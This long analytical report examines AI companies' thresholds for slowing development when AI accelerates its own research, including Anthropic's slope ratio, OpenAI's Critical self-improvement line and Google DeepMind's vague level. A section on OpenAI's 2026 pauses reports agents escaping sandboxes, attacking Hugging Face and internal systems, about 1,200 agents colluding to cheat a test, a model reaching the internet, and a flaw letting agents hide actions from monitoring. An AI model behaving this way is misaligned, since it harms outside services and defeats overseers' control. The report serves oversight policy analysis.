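Anthropic also asked technical employees how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic said it took this result seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. But it estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace through employee productivity would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about fortyfold.

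The poll was less reliable than the number makes it seem. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.7 card that it was an informal Slack poll, which 130 people chose to answer. They picked from a list of set values, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question would not produce reliable figures.

Greenblatt's main complaint was that the meaning of "productivity" was unclear. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is less useful because people working in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much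 weaker claim because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Greenblatt then worked out what the strongest of these meanings would imply. Suppose AI makes all employees work L times as fast while the computing power for experiments stays the same. In Greenblatt's model, methods then improve L^0.55 times as fast, because labour and computing power contribute in nearly equal parts. Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs, which don't speed up, account for the rest:

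speed of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

If L is 4, methods improve about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress requires an L of about 5.3, far below Anthropic's figure of 40.

The exponent, 0.55, is a judgement. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice changes the verdict.

| Exponent on labour | Speed of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
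|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

If the exponent is 0.7, a true fourfold speed-up would already have more than doubled Anthropic's pace. The same formula yields Anthropic's requirement of a fortyfold gain only if the exponent is about 0.25, slightly below the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

Some of this disagreement may come from answering different questions. Greenblatt calculates the speed-up at a given moment and leaves out the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Anthropic mentions this difficulty, and it helps explain Cotra's tenfold figure. But Greenblatt notes that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also implies a requirement of only about eightfold. If Anthropic uses a different model to decide whether it has crossed its threshold, Greenblatt wants it to publish the model or let a third party examine it.

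Greenblatt does not believe the fourfold figure in its strong sense. His best guess in the spring of 2026 was that AI was as useful as making Anthropic's employees work about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula would speed up progress by about 18%. If he had believed the poll, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. That large a change in his forecast would have depended on a word the Slack poll did not define. Surveys could still be useful if companies defined their terms, questioned people who had thought about the matter, and let an outside group run the interviews, as Greenblatt proposes.

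### The models that followed

Later models could help show whether the jump would last. Claude Opus 4.7, in April, scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error, and Opus 4.8 was also on the trend. These results provide little evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview widely only since 24 February, which left little time for it to affect Opus 4.7. Neither Opus model beat Mythos Preview, so neither entered the slope calculation.

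The better test came on 9 June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported a score of 161.29, against 158.91 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals nearly 14 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old line than Mythos Preview had. It was about the same distance above the line.

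In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, becoming the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive". The score is somewhat at odds with Mowshowitz's explanation, since an Opus model had now reached the level of the Mythos models. Although the score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, the company left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, saying the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 "our previous frontier". Leaving it out probably made little difference, but with so few models on the later line, whether to include one is a significant choice.

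Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gave the new model 161.98. The recalculated index put Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, nearly two points below its June score. The gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was therefore 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 a year. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The scores fit that reading better than a lasting acceleration, though their margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate change in speed.

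METR's tests were broadly consistent with this. It tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the results fit a "roughly on-trend" advance, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR also reviewed scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic employee. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than other Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model, which suggested an above-trend gain in some of the skills that AI research needs. It remained weaker than experts at work requiring judgement, and METR suspected that the skills that had improved were not enough on their own for drastic acceleration. METR said it had not checked whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold.

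Meanwhile, Anthropic's unpublished measurements of how much AI speeds up the company's own research were changing. Anthropic has published some results in *When AI builds itself* but keeps most of them secret for competitive reasons. In June it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. In July it wrote only "short of". The August Risk Report mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration, and the September card added that the indicators lag, so Anthropic would have difficulty detecting a very recent change.

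The August report also covered models that the public trend leaves out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal system that appeared more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic did not plan to release. When Anthropic announced scores for Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave none for Model 2. A trend line through released models can look steady while the company's internal models, which could speed up its research, improve faster.

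Anthropic had also devised a new test of whether AI could replace its staff. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic therefore has something close to a number fixed in advance for the first route to the threshold, replacing its researchers, but still has none for the second route.

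The published slope ratio was highest in April, when Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold. In September the published scores showed no further acceleration, yet about two months later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right both times, but an outsider who followed only the public trend would have raised a false alarm in the spring and missed the crossing in the autumn.

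### Anthropic's trend line and Epoch's

Epoch AI's public index did not show the 2026 jump, although the two organisations use nearly the same method. Fist and Khan noted that the index showed no sign of a speed-up as of August 2026, and Epoch's September results continued the linear trend of about 14 points a year that began in late 2024.

Epoch and Anthropic also disagree about the past trend. Epoch's trend steepens when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic describes a single straight line from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6. This is probably because Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, so Anthropic's line includes only a few months of the slower period. Anthropic's earlier slope, 13.6 points a year in the April recalculation, is close to Epoch's slope for the reasoning era.

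Anthropic's policy in April 2026 still used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, but the company tested Mythos Preview against a faster, more recent pace. A slope ratio of 1.86 against the recent pace could easily have been above 3 against the older one. In that case, Anthropic could still have attributed the acceleration to human research, but the ratio would have been too far above the threshold to leave anything but the cause open to debate.

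The disagreement about 2026 has a different source. Anthropic tracks its own best models, whereas Epoch's main trend tracks the best models in the world. If a company is four points behind the leader and its next model gains eight, its own best score rises by eight points, but the world's best rises by only four. The benchmarks also differ. Anthropic relies mostly on internal tests, which its researchers watch while they develop models, and only a few results link those tests to Epoch's public data. A jump on one index can therefore be smaller on the other even if both calculations are correct.

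The line a trigger should use depends on its purpose. Anthropic wants to catch a feedback loop inside one company. Such a loop could begin well before it affected the world's best score, so Anthropic's own models are the right ones to watch, including those it never releases. Epoch's line, which anyone can check, is more relevant to a government that wants to know whether hospitals, software companies and regulators have time to adapt.

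## The speed thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's speed threshold is far higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubled pace. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would halt development if a model made AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 and sustained that rate for several months. Google DeepMind has a comparable threshold but gives no number.

The current version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, when the company wrote that it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical, the highest risk level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was still promising a revision in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach a Critical level, for cybersecurity.

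### High and Critical self-improvement

The framework covers three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One concerns cyberattacks, another concerns biological or chemical weapons, and the third is self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each kind has a High and a Critical threshold.

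| Self-improvement threshold | What OpenAI must observe | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
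| Critical, lagging indicator | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same halt |

OpenAI's High threshold depends on a model's level of capability, and reaching it triggers only a mild response. OpenAI treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting, and as the deadline for significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, accepts that the threshold is low enough, because models below it "aren't scary in this category".

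OpenAI's promise to halt work at Critical self-improvement is much stronger than anything Anthropic now promises for its own threshold, but it is unclear when the halt would end. OpenAI would stop until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, that wording would let the company resume work once it had written the standard down. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so OpenAI would presumably have to meet the standard too.

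OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

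OpenAI's reason for the Critical threshold is that much faster research could create new risks more quickly than its current oversight could identify and reduce them. This is the argument from response time, but it doesn't explain the factor of five. OpenAI hasn't said so, but it could defend that factor if its safety checks took about four weeks, because at five times the old speed a new generation would arrive about every four weeks, just as the checks on the last one finished.

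### What counts as a generation

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models. It suggests that the same step might take "just 4 weeks" at the Critical pace, a fifth of the original time, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks. But the original time depends on which dates one uses. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, 14 weeks before it announced o3. The full versions came out 19 weeks apart, in December 2024 and April 2025. A fifth of the original time is therefore between about 2.8 and 3.8 weeks.

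The harder problem is deciding when a later model has improved by the same amount. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", or give any way to compare the gains from different releases. The essay proposes a halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. The best models can now do tasks that take people about a working week. Two months is about 3.1 doublings away, so if the horizon continues to double every 3.6 months, the halt would begin in about 11 months, around the autumn of 2027. This threshold would be easier to check than OpenAI's, but only if METR could still measure horizons that long. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

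### The cost of waiting for confirmation

A rule that requires a sustained speed-up has a built-in delay. If progress is s times as fast as before and the company takes c months to confirm it, models advance in that time as much as they would have in s × c months at the old speed. If progress is five times as fast, a three-month wait allows as much progress as fifteen months at the old speed, and a six-month wait allows as much as two and a half years. In OpenAI's example of one generation every four weeks, about three generations would arrive during a three-month wait.

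The wait also begins late, because progress is unlikely to go from normal to fivefold speed overnight. Suppose the pace doubles every six months. It reaches five times the old speed after about 14 months, and by then the models have made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old speed. Three more months at the fivefold pace bring that total to about 50 months, so the company would stop after 17 months with about four years' worth of progress. The pace would reach a threshold of double the old speed, like Anthropic's, after only six months, when the models had made about nine months' worth of progress.

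The leading indicator is supposed to give an earlier warning, but it is a superhuman research scientist, which is already a very advanced system. A company could greatly speed up its research with AI that was only as good as its staff, or better at just some of the work.

A trigger without any waiting time has the opposite fault, because it can go off on an error in the measurements. The time needed to tell a real speed-up from noise depends on how large the speed-up is:

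months needed = margin of error / ((s − 1) × normal monthly gain)

The best score on Epoch AI's index normally rises by about 1.2 points a month, and a single model's score is uncertain by about 3.3 points either way.

| New pace | Months until the extra gain exceeds the margin of error | Old-speed progress in that time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 3.5 |

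A small acceleration takes a long time to confirm, but a fivefold one should be visible within about three weeks if the company has a new model to test by then. OpenAI therefore doesn't need several months to rule out errors in the scores. A better reason to wait is that a one-time jump, like the one Claude Mythos Preview made, would look like a fivefold pace for five or six weeks. Two months would be enough to rule that out, but if the fivefold pace were real, AI would advance in that time by as much as it used to in ten months.

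The company could also hold off on starting larger training runs at the first sign of a fivefold pace, before making a final decision, and start them again if the next models fell back to the old trend. A false alarm would then delay those runs by a few weeks, while waiting through a real acceleration could lose the company a year or more of preparation.

### Google DeepMind's unspecified acceleration

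Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, contains two for machine-learning research.

The acceleration level is a rate trigger, which a model reaches when its use in AI development has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The automation level is a level trigger, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Automating every team's work would be much harder, since some teams do much less routine work than others.

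Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration is substantial, which years to use for the historical rates, how to measure progress or how long the acceleration must last. Whether the threshold is met can depend on these choices. On Epoch AI's index, progress is more than twice as fast as it was before reasoning models, which most people would call substantial, but it has not accelerated since they arrived. Google DeepMind would also have to decide whether its model caused the acceleration.

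The acceleration level is also a lagging one, because its wording requires that people have already used the model and that progress has already sped up. The main responses are tighter security for the model's weights and a safety case, which is a written argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, and in 2025 it extended this to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for machine-learning research. A weak safety case could delay the model's use, but Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, has not tied either level to a halt in training.

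A vague threshold lets a company respond to evidence that nobody foresaw. But Google DeepMind could also see its research speed up threefold and argue in good faith that it was still some way from the threshold. OpenAI's threshold is loosely worded and its number is probably too high, but an outsider can at least argue that a particular set of results meets the threshold.

### What OpenAI publishes about its own research

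OpenAI has begun to publish data that could help others judge how close it is to these thresholds. Naam, who doubts most forecasts of rapid progress, says OpenAI has set the standard for openness and criticises Anthropic for releasing much less.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern sounds like a step towards the mid-career assistant in the High threshold, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it had reached that threshold.

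The most informative figures are about the tasks researchers give to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Agents still needed a lot of help. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

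The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method and measured how often coding agents succeeded without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

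METR's curve can turn these figures into a rough time horizon. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The October figure is far below the working week METR measures on its own tasks. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. Naam's comparisons imply a similar figure, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. This is only an illustration, because two success rates are just enough to draw the curve and leave no data to check it.

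The change since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and increased the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its figures. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers gave better agents harder problems.

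OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and in October the figure was $2,400. Some of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for every researcher's day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds to both totals. But researchers do value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep using them for three months.

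Evidence about whether people or AI agents supply the ideas may matter more. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. By November, the researchers it interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

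### The choice of experiments

OpenAI's success rates do not separate research taste from programming skill. A test could separate them by having each model decide which experiments to run and draw conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model. The test would still leave out choosing which problem to work on, a large part of research.

Better taste would matter because experiment time limits how much a project gains from faster human work. In Anthropic's example, a project takes five weeks of human work and five weeks of experiments. If better choices halved the experiment time, the project would take seven and a half weeks instead of ten, and methods would improve a third faster with no change in the human work. Faster human work would then help more, because the experiments would set a minimum of two and a half weeks instead of five.

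### From research tasks to overall speed

OpenAI's figures on tasks and usage do not measure how fast AI is improving overall. For example, suppose agents instantly did 46% of the human work in Anthropic's example. The human work would fall from 5 weeks to 2.7, the whole project would take 7.7 weeks instead of 10, and methods would improve 30% faster. Since larger training runs account for half of the progress in that example and would not speed up, overall progress would be only about 15% faster. The true effect could be smaller, because OpenAI's 46% covers only delegated tasks of a certain length, or larger, because agents do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

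OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements for much the same reason. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine the pace. Computing power may also become a tighter limit. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown greatly, so the increase was not due to agents alone.

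Companies also define success differently. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% don't show which company has automated more of its research.

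A score for overall capability would be a better basis for OpenAI's threshold, and the company's November report includes one, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI could state how many points separate o1 from o3 and how long that gain took, then measure how long its newest models, including unreleased ones, take to gain the same number of points. That would make "generational model improvement" something outsiders could check, although equal gains in points might not represent equal gains in danger.

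METR has come closest to an outside estimate of speed, though for Anthropic rather than OpenAI. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Work with less clear goals may have sped up less. Even for clearly defined tasks, where AI does best, the whole interval is far below the fivefold pace at which OpenAI has promised to halt.

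## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in July and September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody had measured a pace of progress close to the fivefold rate at which OpenAI had promised to halt. In August, OpenAI also restricted work on one model, Astra, because of early signs that it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

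### The July shutdown

During a test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. METR and Redwood Research investigated the events of 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unapproved message board, and that agents worked together for days on ways to cheat on the test.

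On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, while staff strengthened the research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended monitoring to more of the work. Other research continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

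The shutdown came a week after the period METR studied, and four days after Hugging Face announced it had detected an attack. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. An event trigger can't work until someone notices the event, and noticing can take much longer than a few days. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems as early as April. That search covered about 141,000 test records and still missed a case from January. Anthropic disclosed that case only on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million records, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026).

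### The August restriction on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It moved all work on the model to higher-security research environments and began monitoring all its tool use, in addition to its training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

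This time OpenAI had a written rule to follow, because its Preparedness Framework had named the capability in advance and specified a response. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, about three weeks before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. That was sensible, because if the early evidence had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost only some time and engineering work. The restriction did not keep the model from the public for long, and OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra within about a month.

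OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August it was still on hold, while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI attributed the general slowdown to the July incident and the evidence about Astra.

### How much OpenAI slowed down

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) described OpenAI as pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's figures for the week after 7 August suggest a much smaller change. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

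These three numbers are enough to work out the change in the total. Let A be the computing power that Astra-class models used before the restriction and B the amount that the other models used:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models used about a quarter of total computing power before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. OpenAI made up all but 15% of the fall in their use, so the total fell by only about 2%. If A is the computing power these models used before the restriction, the total fell by 0.15 × 0.592 × A, or about 0.09 × A, from 3.9 × A.

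Research may have slowed by more than that, because a chip probably contributes less when researchers have to move it to their second choice of experiment. The next table shows how large this effect could be, assuming that every chip contributed equally to progress before the restriction.

| Value of a chip after the move, compared with before | Loss of research progress |
|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
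| Half | 9% |
| Nothing | 15% |

Even in the last row, OpenAI would lose about one day of progress a week. The loss could be larger if work on Astra was worth more per chip than other work, which is plausible for a company's best model. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, and their baseline is one that the July restrictions had already reduced. OpenAI describes the July fall as sharp but gives no percentage.

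OpenAI concluded that when new controls block one use of computing power, that power goes to other uses. This is a serious problem for any trigger whose response applies to only one model. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it gave outsiders almost no extra time to prepare for the models OpenAI could build with the same chips.

Other signs suggest that the effect on the overall pace was small. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, while the restrictions were in force. Willison (2026), a software developer, read off OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess was that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, Astra was speeding up OpenAI's research while the company was restricting research on it.

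A complete two-week stop would also be hard to detect from outside. Two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point on Epoch AI's index, far less than the margin of error in a single model's score, so nobody could confirm such a pause from public test scores.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the August restriction did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for the work itself, for as long as the monitoring continues.

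### The September pause

On 20 September, about seven weeks after the two-week July pause ended, a research model in training gained limited access to the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause covered more activities than the July one, although the model had done far less damage.

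OpenAI announced the wider pause around 25 September, hours after it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Training restarted on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement.

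Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

Anthropic also revealed a temporary pause in some of its AI training which, like OpenAI's, was a response to attacks by AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

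### What set off each step

| Step | What OpenAI had observed | Closest kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July shutdown and two-week pause | Agents had broken into outside services and its own systems | Event |
| August restriction on Astra | Early evidence of Critical cyber capabilities | Level |
| Hold on the largest planned run | The July incident and the evidence about Astra | Event and level |
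| September pause | A model in training had reached the live internet | Event |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more persistent and might act without permission | Level, though it concerns what the model tends to do as well as what it can do |

The table has no rate trigger, but people at OpenAI were worried about speed. In its August announcement, the company wrote that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made its safety work more urgent. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily because the acceleration of AI was creating new dangers (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

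Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By September he was talking to staff about a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

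Altman's podcast remark is the argument from response time. It explains why he might want slower progress in general, but not why OpenAI stopped on 20 July in particular. Neither he nor the company, when it explained its pauses, said what speed would be too fast. The conditions for restarting didn't involve speed either. OpenAI resumed training when it believed its own systems were secure. If it had paused because progress was too fast, it would presumably have waited for some measure of progress to fall, or for people outside the company to catch up.

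Rapid progress may still have been an underlying cause. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI is improving much faster than computer security, so more models will escape unless companies deliberately slow down. On this view, the July incident was a late sign that progress had become too fast for OpenAI's safeguards. That is plausible, but weak security could cause the same incident at any pace. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would need to know whether its safeguards had been adequate for earlier models or had never been good enough.

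The November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would apply to the level of capability, however quickly a company reached it.

### From incidents to standing rules

In its accounts of the shutdown, OpenAI mentions no earlier promise to stop training after a break-in, so the July incident was not strictly a trigger. The company improvised a response and has since written some rules that come closer to real triggers.

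OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A mistaken pause does little harm, because staff pause only one activity and can restart it.

The September pause followed a broader kind of rule, based on OpenAI's safety case for its training. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, the argument for continuing failed too. Any assumption in a safety case can therefore serve as an event trigger, without anyone having to predict how a model might break it. On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for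 frontier AI training*, proposing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case could also contain a rate trigger. For example, a company might assume that its next model will score at most a set number of points higher than the one it tested, and stop training if an early version exceeds that limit. OpenAI has not announced such a rule.

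### Who decided when to resume

OpenAI itself decided when to end each pause. After the July shutdown, its staff reviewed the affected work piece by piece. Some of it resumed under the new controls, and some had to wait for further changes. Safety and alignment research had priority. OpenAI's August announcement does not name the person or committee that approved the restarts.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, argues that the company's employees alone should not decide how quickly to resume training. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control over safety and security. The campaign says these commitments cover that decision, so the nonprofit is accountable for it.

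METR and Redwood did not approve the July restart. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced. They studied how the agents had behaved and published their findings in late August, about three weeks after the two-week pause had ended.

Another model reached the internet in September, which showed that the evidence for the July restart had been incomplete. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then tested its defences more aggressively by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training. This is better evidence than a review on paper, although it can't show that the defences would hold against a stronger model.

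OpenAI described the tests publicly on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood had announced that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

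## Proposals from outside the companies for when to slow down

Some people outside the companies want development to slow earlier than Anthropic or OpenAI has promised. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, proposes that a company pause once AI has doubled the speed of its software progress. The AI Futures Project would start slowing development when AI can replace a company's programmers. The Institute for Progress argues that agreeing on a threshold early could bring together people with very different forecasts, but it has not picked one.

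### Davidson's threshold of threefold software progress

In a rough research note, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Davidson considers an AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, such as better training methods, data and prompts. For example, if the computation needed to train a given model used to halve every 12 months, it would now halve every four months, falling to one-eighth in a year.

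He worries especially about software because the need for chips currently restrains competition in two ways. Companies have to wait for new chips or for the money to buy them, and each can guess from a rival's stock of chips whether it is racing ahead. Neither restraint would apply if progress came from software alone. A company that could not rule out a sudden leap by a competitor would have a reason to rush, and a company that did leap ahead could gain illegitimate power before regulators responded.

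Davidson chose a factor of three because he thinks reaching it would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of research tasks and be followed soon by still faster progress. His choice is a judgement, but it is close to Anthropic's threshold. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computation contribute equally to progress, so if methods improve three times as fast and computation grows as before, overall progress doubles. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides on the same proposal, also attributes about half of recent progress to software.

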